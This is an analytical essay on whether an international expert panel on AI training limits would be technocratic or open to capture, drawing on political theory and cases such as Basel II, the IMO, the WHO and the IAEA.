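Technocracy is rule in which officials settle political questions on the basis of their expertise rather than a public mandate. Expertise alone is not technocracy. The UN's scientific panel on AI has expert members, but it only publishes findings. Bureaucracy is administration by permanent officials who follow set rules, and it need not involve political decisions, as in a passport office. States can also delegate power to people who claim no special knowledge of the subject, such as judges. The training panel would have expert members, a staff and delegated power. It would be technocratic if its members used that power to decide questions that their knowledge can't answer.

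In *On Democracy*, the American political theorist Robert Dahl (1998) uses the example of a doctor to show the limits of expert authority. A good doctor knows better than the patient how to diagnose and treat an illness, so the patient may sensibly follow the doctor's advice, but that doesn't mean the doctor should decide whether the patient has the treatment. Dahl quotes an adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He adds that nearly every important policy involves a choice that evidence alone can't settle, between good ends that conflict, such as preserving a wilderness and keeping miners in work.

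### A panel that sets the training limit

The panel has to answer factual questions about what models of a given size can do and how likely they are to cause a disaster. It also has to make value judgments about how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear it.

Suppose the panel must choose one of three limits and its members agree on all the facts. They think a disaster would kill a million people, and they have estimated the yearly benefit and the yearly chance of disaster under each limit. They then calculate

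net benefit = yearly benefit − (chance of disaster × deaths × value of a life)

All the figures below are invented.

| Limit on training | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Net benefit if a life is worth $2 million | If $10 million | If $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $20 billion | 0.01% | $19.8 billion | $19 billion | **$15 billion** |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 billion | 0.1% | $48 billion | **$40 billion** | $0 |
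| 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 billion | 1% | **$80 billion** | $0 | −$400 billion |

The same facts could support any of the three limits, depending on the value assigned to a life. If the panel announced 10²⁵ as a scientific finding, it would be assigning that value without saying so. American regulators typically use a figure above $10 million, while governments of poor countries would normally use much less, so a worldwide panel would have to decide whose figure to apply. Many people would reject the whole method and refuse to accept a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths for any amount of money.

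The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Suppose a country with no AI industry would receive 1% of the benefits but suffer 4% of the deaths. If a life is valued at $2 million, a limit of 10²⁶ gives the country $1 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $0.8 billion, a net gain of $0.2 billion. Under a limit of 10²⁵, its net gain is $0.42 billion, so it would prefer the stricter limit, although the looser one is better for the world as a whole.

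One solution is for politicians to decide the question of value and leave the rest to the panel. If governments set the acceptable risk at 0.1% a year, the panel would have to choose a limit of 10²⁵. But suppose the true risks might be ten times higher or lower than those in the table. The panel would then choose 10²⁴ if its pessimists prevailed and 10²⁶ if its optimists did. Separating facts from values therefore works only to the extent that the experts agree on the facts.

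Even factual findings involve some value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. If tests suggest but do not prove that an AI model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a panel must weigh the benefits lost by calling the model dangerous too early against the lives that could be lost by waiting too long. The panel could avoid some of these judgments by reporting a probability instead of a verdict.

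The EU has partly separated the two roles. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change within three months. Less depends on this threshold, though, because crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

### The case for independent experts

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, gives what is probably the best argument for independent regulators. Majone thinks the main reason to delegate is credibility rather than expertise, since politicians already write very detailed tax laws and parliaments can hire consultants when they need technical help. An elected government holds power only for a time and can't bind its successors. It also has little incentive to adopt policies whose benefits will come after the next election, so people doubt its long-term promises.

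Majone's example is American utilities. A company that has laid pipes can't move them elsewhere, so local politicians are tempted to win votes by forcing prices below cost. Investors who expect this will not pay for the pipes. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created their own utility commissions, and some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from forcing prices down.

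The same reasoning applies across borders. National regulators will be tempted to go easy on their own country's polluters, so a promise to punish them is more believable if a supranational body supervises enforcement. The training limit fits this argument well because the benefits of a bigger model could arrive before the next election, while the disaster might come much later or never. The American reporting rule for large training runs lasted only about 15 months. Governments that trusted the panel to hold everyone to the limit would also have less reason to fear falling behind.

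But credibility is easier to achieve with a stable rule, and the panel would have to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improved. Companies could rely only on the panel's judgment, not on any particular number. *The crisis of long-termism* makes a related criticism of the EU, whose Commission, court and central bank justified their independence by claiming to be more far-sighted than national politicians. The article argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated when officials keep having to improvise in emergencies.

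Majone also argues that regulation is mostly about efficiency. A regulator that corrects a market failure, such as pollution, can in principle leave everyone better off, and experts are good at finding out how. Redistribution takes from some people to give to others, so it needs majority support. The training limit in the example does more than correct a market failure, so this argument does not justify leaving it to the panel. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ costs $50 billion a year, paid mostly by AI companies and their customers, while the whole world shares the reduction in risk. Majone says that when a regulator's decisions have large effects outside its narrow field, only elected politicians should resolve the resulting conflicts of value, so by his own standard the panel should not make the final decision on the limit.

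Peter Haas, an American political scientist, explained how experts can bring governments to agree. In a 1992 article, he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In earlier research on pollution in the Mediterranean, he found that the countries where such experts gained access to decision-makers became the strongest supporters of a joint clean-up plan. The experts had no power over governments, but they changed what governments thought was in their interest.

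Haas's definition also includes shared values, so a government that takes advice from such a community gets the community's moral views along with its science. This may be harmless when nearly everyone shares the goal, such as a cleaner sea. AI researchers agree less about both the facts and the values. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. Whoever picked the training panel's members would therefore largely decide the limit.

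Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik give the most direct reply to the charge of technocracy in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009). They argue that international bodies can strengthen democracy at home by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and improving public debate.

Keohane and colleagues' main example of special interests is trade. Congress used to give organised industries the tariffs they asked for, which led to the record tariffs of 1930. Since 1934, trade agreements have made it easier for American governments to act for consumers and exporters, who are numerous but badly organised. Keohane and colleagues think special interests are most likely to win when their gains are concentrated and certain, while everyone else's losses are diffuse, uncertain or far in the future. The training limit fits this description well, since a few companies would gain a great deal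 from a loose one.

On rights, they point out that the European Court of Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960, about 80% of them in favour of the person who complained. On debate, they credit international scientific assessments with building agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also argue that a state can join such a body without giving up self-government, because it accepts limits on its own policies in return for some influence over other countries' policies. A treaty might, for example, give voters in Kenya a little say over AI training runs in California, where they currently have none.

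Keohane and colleagues explicitly oppose handing decisions to unaccountable experts. If an elite international body repeatedly overrode the informed will of a fairly represented public, they write, the result would be "benign technocracy, perhaps, but not democracy". They consider only whether international bodies help or harm democracy inside countries, particularly rich ones, and set aside whether powerful countries dominate weak ones. The training limit raises that second question directly, because most of the countries at risk have no leading AI companies.

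### Whether voters could control the panel

Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Even in old democracies, citizens struggle to control foreign policy. To control an international body equally well, they would need to follow its decisions about as closely as they follow national politics. They would also need something like parties competing for office across borders, and elected representatives able to supervise the officials.

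Any voting system would also be unfair to someone. If votes on the training limit were allocated by population, India and China would together have about a third of them. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu would count as much as India. Dahl thought people would accept losing such votes only if they had a common identity, which might take generations to develop. Without one, he expected political and bureaucratic elites to settle most questions by bargaining.

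Keohane and colleagues reply that Dahl's standard would condemn many respected national institutions. Voters can't dismiss constitutional judges or central bankers either, and democracies make them independent on purpose. The comparison has some merit, but it fits a national agency better than a treaty panel. Majone points out that a simple majority in the German parliament could have changed the law protecting Germany's central bank, while changing the European Central Bank's status takes the consent of every member state. The training panel would be more like the European bank. If amending the treaty required unanimity, one government that liked the limit could keep it in place even if all the others wanted to change it.

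Majone thinks politicians should find it neither too easy nor too hard to overrule a regulator. He praises a German procedure in which the economics minister can allow a merger that the competition office has forbidden, but only after getting the opinion of another independent body. Ministers have rarely done so, because everyone can see the interference. An international equivalent would need someone with the minister's authority, and it is not obvious who that would be.

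Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, wanted to solve this problem by extending democracy beyond the nation. In *The Lure of Technocracy* (2015), he criticised European leaders and officials for settling other countries' budgets and reforms during the euro crisis with little parliamentary control. He feared that technocrats without democratic roots would put competitiveness and markets ahead of voters' demands for social justice. He proposed putting the European Parliament on an equal footing with the national governments.

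Majone had already argued that European voters supported a common market but opposed a political union. He concluded that the lack of parliamentary democracy at the European level was itself "democratically justified". Habermas thought politicians had avoided putting the choice to voters clearly. Habermas's remedy is not available for a worldwide training limit, because there is no world parliament to strengthen. His worry about bias still applies, because economists on the panel could estimate lost revenue fairly well, but nobody has a comparable measure of how unfair it is to expose other countries to a risk they did not choose.

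### Political backlash

Even people who care only about results have reason to worry about technocracy, because the public may turn against it. Michael Zürn, a German political scientist, argues in *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018) that international bodies now strongly affect national life but still justify their authority mainly by their expertise. As that authority grows, people find this justification inadequate and contest it, and dissatisfied states build rival institutions. He has also argued that independent bodies help authoritarian populists, who can claim to speak for a majority that nobody consults.

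Jan Eijking of Oxford University gives several examples of backlash in Changing Global Orders' *Beyond 'Following the Experts'*, including the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, the Brexit campaign and attacks on the WHO during the Covid pandemic. These fit Zürn's account but don't prove it, since people were also angry about jobs lost to trade and frightened by the pandemic. The WHO case is also hard to square with that account, because the organisation can't impose the lockdowns its opponents feared. A body can therefore provoke a backlash without having much authority, so limiting the panel's powers might not prevent one.

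As evidence on the other side, Keohane and colleagues cite European polls from 2001 in which people trusted courts, agencies and the military more than legislatures and elected politicians. But these polls are old and mostly concern national institutions, and people may trust their own judges and still resent a foreign panel. Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* proposes sorting independent bodies into types before judging whether they threaten democracy.

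Some critics think the expert style mostly hides politics. Gartzke and Naoi's *Multilateralism and Democracy* (2011), a reply to Keohane and colleagues, argues that international organisations can harm democracies because they are "highly political", not because they are technocratic. Eijking's historical research partly supports this. The commission of experts that planned the Suez Canal in 1855 brought useful knowledge of engineering and geology, but its promoters also used its technical work to avoid questions about land ownership and sovereignty. Eijking concludes that international organisations choose their experts and sometimes ignore them. Governments could likewise use the training panel to present a bargain between the United States and China as a scientific result.

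Eijking thinks organisations need public support as well as experts, and that this support depends on fair representation, a fair division of burdens and ways to hold the powerful accountable. For the panel, this suggests that more research on what models can do would make the limit better informed but would not make it much more acceptable to a country that had no part in choosing it.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

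Dahl admitted that democracies need experts and that combining the two is a serious problem, but he left it aside. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to solve it. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker argues that unelected officials hold too much government power. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he adds that judges can't make up for voters' inability to remove these officials. He agrees with Majone that the need for expertise does not justify making officials independent of politicians, because experts can advise politicians, who then decide.

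Tucker thinks a democracy should shield an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate and only if the agency meets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. The table applies these conditions to the training panel and to an imagined international biosafety regulator that would license high-security laboratories and decide which experiments on dangerous microbes to allow.

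| Tucker's condition | Training panel | Biosafety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can specify the goal | Fails | Meets it for laboratory safety |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major cost | Fails on stability | Mostly meets it |
| Politicians can't credibly commit to the policy themselves | Meets it | Meets it |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Fails | Meets it for laboratory safety |
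| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Fails | Fails on risky experiments |
| A legislature can oversee the agency | Fails | Fails |
| Public esteem can keep officials loyal to the goal | Might meet it | Might meet it |

Governments could try to set the panel a maximum risk of disaster as its goal. Tucker suggests something similar for financial stability, with lawmakers saying how often they will tolerate a severe crisis. But it would be hard to check whether the panel had met the goal. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the risk were 0.1%, it would be about 99%. The public could therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the panel had set the limit ten times too loosely. Laboratory accidents, however, are common enough to count. The SARS virus, for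 example, infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the 2003 epidemic.

Preferences about AI are not yet stable, as the short-lived American reporting rule and the delays to the EU's AI Act show. Preferences about dangerous microbes are much steadier, since hardly anyone wants a laboratory to start a pandemic and nearly every state has renounced biological weapons. Both regulators easily pass the test of credible commitment, because safety costs money now and its benefit is preventing disasters later.

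The tools available for the training limit are weak, because improving algorithms and hidden clusters would both undermine it. Outside experts exist, but many of the best work for the companies that the panel would regulate, a problem covered in "Capture by companies, by states and by an agency's own interests". Sealed cabinets, filtered air and staff training have a long record in laboratories. Screening orders for newly designed DNA is less reliable, so a biosafety regulator would have a weaker basis for its decisions there.

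The panel fails on values for the reasons in the worked example, and a limit would also affect the balance of power. If states could keep the models they already had, as MIRI proposes, a ban would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Most laboratory safety rules involve no choice of this size. Deciding whether to allow an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily does involve one, because the experiment might help scientists prepare a vaccine and might also cause the pandemic they fear. The American government, not a laboratory inspector, decided to stop funding some of this research in 2014 and to resume in 2017.

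Neither regulator would answer to a legislature. National parliaments could question their own government's delegates but could not summon or dismiss the regulators' officials. AI companies' secrets would make oversight harder still. Money and Banking describes a similar problem with bank supervision, where the public cannot see much of the information behind a decision.

Esteem is more promising, since the IAEA and the OPCW have both won the Nobel Peace Prize. But members of the training panel would be blamed for any medicine or business that a strict limit delayed, and they would get no visible credit for preventing a disaster, whereas central bankers can point to low inflation.

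Tucker treats all seven conditions as necessary, so by his test neither regulator should be independent. This may be too strict, because his conditions are for agencies within a single democracy, and the one about legislatures would rule out independence for almost every international body, including the IAEA's inspectors. Money and Banking applies the conditions less rigidly, concluding that the American central bank meets several of them imperfectly but should stay independent.

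Without the condition about legislatures, the biosafety regulator could reasonably set and enforce laboratory safety rules, as long as governments decided which risky experiments to allow. But the training panel still fails four conditions, which is a strong case for having scientists estimate the risks and governments choose the limit.

The main objection to leaving the choice with governments is that they could be too slow, since a very large cluster could cross MIRI's limit in a few hours. Tucker accepts that agencies may need emergency powers but wants lawmakers to fix the procedure in advance. Emergency changes in MIRI's draft would expire after 30 days, which partly follows this advice, but the Director-General could make them alone, whereas Tucker wants a committee whose members have equal votes.

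## Capture by companies, by states and by an agency's own interests

A committee whose members have equal votes is harder to dominate than a single Director-General. But equal votes offer little protection if most members rely on the companies they regulate, or on one powerful government, for information, money or their next job. The members might then serve those companies or that government while staying within their mandate. This is known as capture, though people allege it much more often than they prove it.

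### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The American economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can force people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler thought every industry with enough political influence would use that power to keep out competitors. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained limits on imports that cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. A cash subsidy of half that amount might have been just as attractive to them, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

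Stigler also looked for industry influence in the details of rules. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, to loads of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the country, weight limits were stricter in states where rail journeys were short and looser in states where many farmers owned trucks.

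Voters put up with such rules partly because the losses are spread thinly, as Keohane and colleagues noted about tariffs. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit five billion people by $2 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would write a letter supporting it to gain $2.

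Stigler's article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that the article also made scholars too quick to see capture. Any regulation leaves someone better off, so a search for winners will always find some. They compare this with a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a son arguing with his father shortly before the killing. The police should take an interest in the son, but the quarrel alone would not convict him.

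Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of three things:

1. A measure of the public interest, stated clearly enough for others to show that it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The measure for judging whether a regulator has been captured is often the hardest part to agree on. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose of the laws that elected politicians have passed. For an international body, the nearest equivalent is its treaty or its own published aims.

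Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they consider the proof of the airlines' intent and action incomplete.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a regulator would produce 100 units of public benefit without interference. If an industry's influence reduces that benefit by 30, the capture is weak, because the regulator still does more good than harm and is worth repairing. If it reduces the benefit by 130, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulator. They call it "corrosive" capture when an industry captures a regulator to weaken its rules.

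They admit that their test will miss some real cases. That is reasonable when deciding whether to blame someone for a past decision. The test is less useful for designing a regulator for dangerous technology, because the harm might already have happened by the time anyone could prove the industry's intent.

### Who can steer a regulator

Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry, but a powerful state can also steer an international body through its share of the budget, the intelligence it supplies, its votes or its threats. The three-part test applies to states in the same way.

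A subtler kind of capture works through a shared outlook. Regulators and the people they regulate may have the same training, attend the same meetings and move between the same jobs, until the regulators sincerely see the industry's problems as their own. *The Political Economy of Basle II*, which is about bank regulation, calls this "a capture of minds" and suggests detecting it by looking for a mismatch between what regulators control and where the market actually fails. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that the industry had deliberately worked to spread its outlook, because people change their minds for many reasons.

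An agency's staff can also steer it towards their own interests, such as a larger budget or wider powers. In a well-known 1999 article, the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore traced the "pathologies" of international organisations to the rules and expertise that give these bureaucracies their authority. Staff may care more about following a rule than about its purpose, apply one remedy to very different countries, or lose touch with the people they are supposed to help.

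Barnett and Finnemore argued in a 2004 book that the International Monetary Fund's remit grew partly because its programmes failed. When a borrower's economy did not recover, the staff concluded that they needed a say in more of its policies. This expansion did not require greed, and something similar could happen in an AI agency. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the staff of the Technical Body would propose changes to the limits on AI training, and many of their jobs would depend on keeping those limits strict.

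### Banks and the Basel II rules

The best-documented international case concerns the Basel Committee, the network of central banks and bank supervisors. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The Committee's first accord, in 1988, required a bank with $100 billion in corporate loans to have $8 billion of capital. Shareholders' money costs banks more than borrowed money, so banks generally want less of it.

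In 1998 the Committee announced that it would replace the accord. Its published aims were to keep the overall level of capital at least as high, to promote equal competition between banks, and to cover risks more fully. Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, found that Basel II, which the Committee completed in 2004, met none of these aims. An official American study estimated that banks using their own risk models would need 15.5% less capital on average, which would cut a requirement of $8 billion by $1.24 billion. A later study by the Committee estimated that such banks would need up to 26.7% less, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more.

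Lall compared the Committee's early proposals with what the large banks' lobby groups wanted and with the outcome:

| Subject | Early proposal | What the lobby wanted | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that borrowers default | Use ratings from outside agencies | Let large banks use their own models | Large banks may use their own models |
| Credit derivatives (contracts that pass on the risk of default) | Extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge |
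| Losses from market prices | Standard formula | Banks' own models | Banks' own models |
| Securitised loans (bundled and resold) | Capital based on outside ratings | Less capital for rated bundles | Less capital for rated bundles |

The Committee had conceded the models for market losses in the mid-1990s and carried them into Basel II.

Lall argues that this happened because the large banks reached the regulators first. A former chairman of the Committee helped found the main lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, and its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II. The institute set up a group to advise on the new rules before negotiations began. Smaller banks became involved only in 2001, when the second draft came out, and a representative of American community banks recalled that the modelling approach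 was "already set in stone" by then. When five large developing countries objected in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to derail the process. National parliaments could have corrected the result, but the rules were so technical that parliaments had little control over them.

The evidence in this case is strong on all three parts of the test. The Committee had published its aims, official studies showed that the accord missed them, and letters and reports record the lobbying. One former member of the Committee told Lall that on trading risks "we were convinced by the industry". The evidence is weakest on cause, because regulators had good reasons to think the 1988 rules were crude, and some may have accepted the banks' models on their merits. But Bank of England and Federal Reserve economists had warned in 1998 that the models were not ready, so the regulators had heard the case against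 them.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews to study the same accord and reached a more cautious conclusion. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always get their way, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. The two accounts are compatible, because Lall's comparison lists only subjects on which the banks won. Measuring the banks' influence would also require knowing how often they lost.

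*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) used leaked records of how regulators from the United States, the UK, Germany, France and Japan voted on Basel II and Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where those banks together had a larger share of the domestic market. The effect was strongest among regulators who had previously worked for large banks. The Basel Committee had to agree unanimously, and it diluted or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals.

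Haselmann and colleagues also collected about 2,000 speeches to see whether an official's tone changed when a proposal threatened the home country's banks. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of Germany's central bank called a limit on the savings from banks' own models "a reasonable approach". A year later he said avoiding such a limit was one of Germany's two priorities.

This is stronger evidence than a list of the banks' victories, because it compares how different countries' regulators treated the same proposal. It still doesn't establish the regulators' motives, since an official might sincerely believe that hurting the largest bank would endanger the whole economy. Haselmann and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but they think the large banks' influence is the most likely one.

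The Basel votes suggest that when an international body requires unanimity, a company can block a rule by persuading its own government's delegate, without influencing the body's staff. On MIRI's two-member Executive Council, an American or Chinese company would need to win over only its own government to block a stricter rule.

### Shipping companies in national delegations

Companies can also join member states' delegations. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) accused the shipping industry of lobbying aggressively to obstruct climate rules at the UN's shipping agency. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks 'Captured' by Industry* reports that researchers found 31 of the 100 member states at the agency's environment committee had brought business representatives to its most recent meeting at the time.

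Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, gave examples the following year. Brazil's delegation had included five advisers from the mining company Vale, which has large shipping interests. Bunker Index (2018) reported that eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry. According to Climate Home News, five states that compete to register ships cheaply, including the Marshall Islands, had registered half the world's fleet and provided 43.5% of the IMO's funding.

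The IMO rejected the charge. Its Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, called its approach "transparent" and "inclusive" in a statement quoted in Marine Link's *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report* (2017), and a spokesperson said that states choose their own delegates. Transparency International accepts in *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* that the IMO does not control who states send.

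A 1997 climate treaty gave the IMO the job of limiting shipping emissions, and that task is a reasonable measure of the public interest. The IMO did not agree even a roadmap towards a strategy until 2016. But climate negotiations are often slow, and nobody has shown that the company delegates changed their governments' positions. A country that earns money from registering ships, or that exports iron ore by sea, might oppose costly rules without pressure from companies. Government and industry interests are as hard to separate here as they were when drug companies objected to the biological weapons protocol, because American officials also had secrets to protect.

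The voting rules also make the IMO harder to capture than the Basel Committee. A majority of states can adopt binding rules, which other countries then enforce even against the ships of states that voted against them (Prehn, 2025). Companies would therefore have to influence many delegations, not just one. The evidence shows that the industry had unusual access but falls well short of proving capture.

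### Advice on influenza in 2009

The WHO declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, which committed some governments to buy vaccine under contracts they had already signed. The virus later turned out to be mild for most people. The WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza had encouraged governments to stockpile antiviral drugs. A year after the declaration, the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write the guidance had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the main antiviral drugs. The scientists had declared these ties elsewhere, but the WHO had not published them. The WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret until the pandemic was over, saying that it wanted to protect them from outside pressure.

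An independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg criticised this secrecy in 2011 but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. The declaration itself does not look like a shift towards industry, because the virus had already reached 74 countries and met the WHO's published criterion, which was based on geographic spread, not deaths.

The advice to stockpile drugs looks more doubtful. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found that Roche's drug Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Its reviewers relied on full trial reports that Roche had taken years to release. Other health agencies had given similar advice based on the published trials, so the payments to advisers may have made little difference, and Roche's control over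 the data probably mattered more.

This case is strong evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of capture. If the WHO had published the advisers' interests in 2004, critics could have judged the advice at the time, and the WHO would have been less open to accusations of a plot. The section "Checks that keep an international regulator accountable" covers rules on conflicts of interest.

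### Pressure from powerful states

States can be more open than companies about their influence. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to decide whether to adopt a charge on ships' emissions. The United States publicly threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees against countries that supported it, and the members voted by 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. It is not clear how many votes the threats changed, since oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia already opposed the charge.

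Iran makes a less direct accusation against the IAEA, saying that American and European influence biases the agency's reports on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Albanian news site Albeu. The strongest evidence for Iran's claim is a 2009 cable, later published by WikiLeaks, in which American diplomats reported that Yukiya Amano, the incoming Director General, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including how to handle Iran. The IAEA also relies partly on intelligence from governments to find secret sites, and these governments, mostly Western, choose what to pass on.

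Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 and came second in an early vote in the Security Council. Albeu reports that some people thought he was too close to President Trump, and that China had reservations about him for that reason. His candidacy gave him a motive to please Washington, but any of the five permanent members could veto him, so he had nearly as much reason to please Moscow and Beijing.

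To pass the second part of the test, Iran would have to show that the agency's reports were false or that it treated similar conduct by Western allies more gently. The best example of gentler treatment is South Korea, an American ally, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium. The IAEA's inspectors reported this in detail. The Board of Governors expressed serious concern but did not formally find a violation or report South Korea to the Security Council. The two cases are not equal, because South Korea had cooperated and the amount was tiny, but the leniency came from the governments on the Board rather than the agency's inspectors.

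The best evidence against Iran's claim about the staff dates from March 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. An agency under American control would hardly have said this days before the United States invaded Iraq.

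Some of what Iran complains about also comes from the rules themselves. Israel never joined the NPT, so the agency has no right to inspect most of its nuclear sites. Many governments consider this unfair, but the agency's staff didn't choose it. The evidence that powerful states influence what happens to the inspectors' findings is much stronger than the evidence that they write the findings.

### What researchers have found about AI

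For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, before most AI rules existed. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. When asked how companies influenced American policy, they most often mentioned setting the agenda (15 interviews), ordinary lobbying (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). But most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

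The interviews also show why the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is so difficult for AI. The experts gave 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in even half of them. One expert might therefore see a delay to a safety rule as capture, while another who cares more about innovation might see it as good policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16% of the articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

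Birhane and colleagues say their count of 249 instances does not measure how much capture there is. Of their 100 articles, members of the team had collected 25 over months of discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. The difference comes from how they chose the articles, and any total depends heavily on that choice.

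The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. For 35, their choices had none in common. They then discussed their disagreements until they agreed, which probably improved the labels but makes it hard to know whether another team would reach the same total.

Several of the mechanisms do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, may be breaking it but has not steered the regulator. The count also does not record whether a tactic worked, and it may miss private meetings, which companies have good reason to keep out of the news.

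The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments. In eight articles, for instance, officials repeated the industry's position along with the argument that regulation harms competitiveness. This is consistent with governments adopting the companies' outlook, though officials also have their own reasons to want a competitive economy.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of its rules for high-risk AI to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Officials may presume that a company obeys the Act if it follows the official standards, so whoever writes the standards has considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, over half the members of the two bodies' joint committee represent companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Others often can't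 afford to take part.

A corporate majority gives companies the opportunity to weaken the standards, but does not prove that they have done so. To show that, someone would have to compare successive drafts with the Act's requirements and trace the changes to company proposals, as Lall did for the Basel rules. Companies also have knowledge that standard writers need, and their interests differ. A hospital software firm, for example, might want strict standards for the model it buys from Microsoft.

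The postponement of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028 is a better candidate for corrosive capture, because companies had campaigned for it and it moved policy away from the dates that elected politicians had set in the 2024 Act. Birhane and colleagues think the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. But the standards were late, and without them many companies would not have known how to comply. The European Parliament and the member governments also approved the postponement, and Carpenter and Moss think changes elected politicians make are less likely to be capture than changes an agency makes on its own. The case for capture would be stronger if companies had deliberately slowed the work on standards and then used the lack of standards to argue for postponement, but no published evidence establishes that they did.

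### Why AI regulators are easier to capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features of an industry that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources held by a few companies. The AI industry has all three. A handful of companies own the most capable models and the computers needed to study them, and employ many of the people who understand them best.

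A regulator that depends on companies for its facts can reach the wrong conclusion even if every fact is true. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the regulator runs the tests, the chance that at least one reveals the danger is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the company runs them and passes on only the most reassuring result, the regulator learns of the danger only if all five tests reveal it, a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Outsiders can take a long time to get the rest of the results, as they did with Roche's trial reports.

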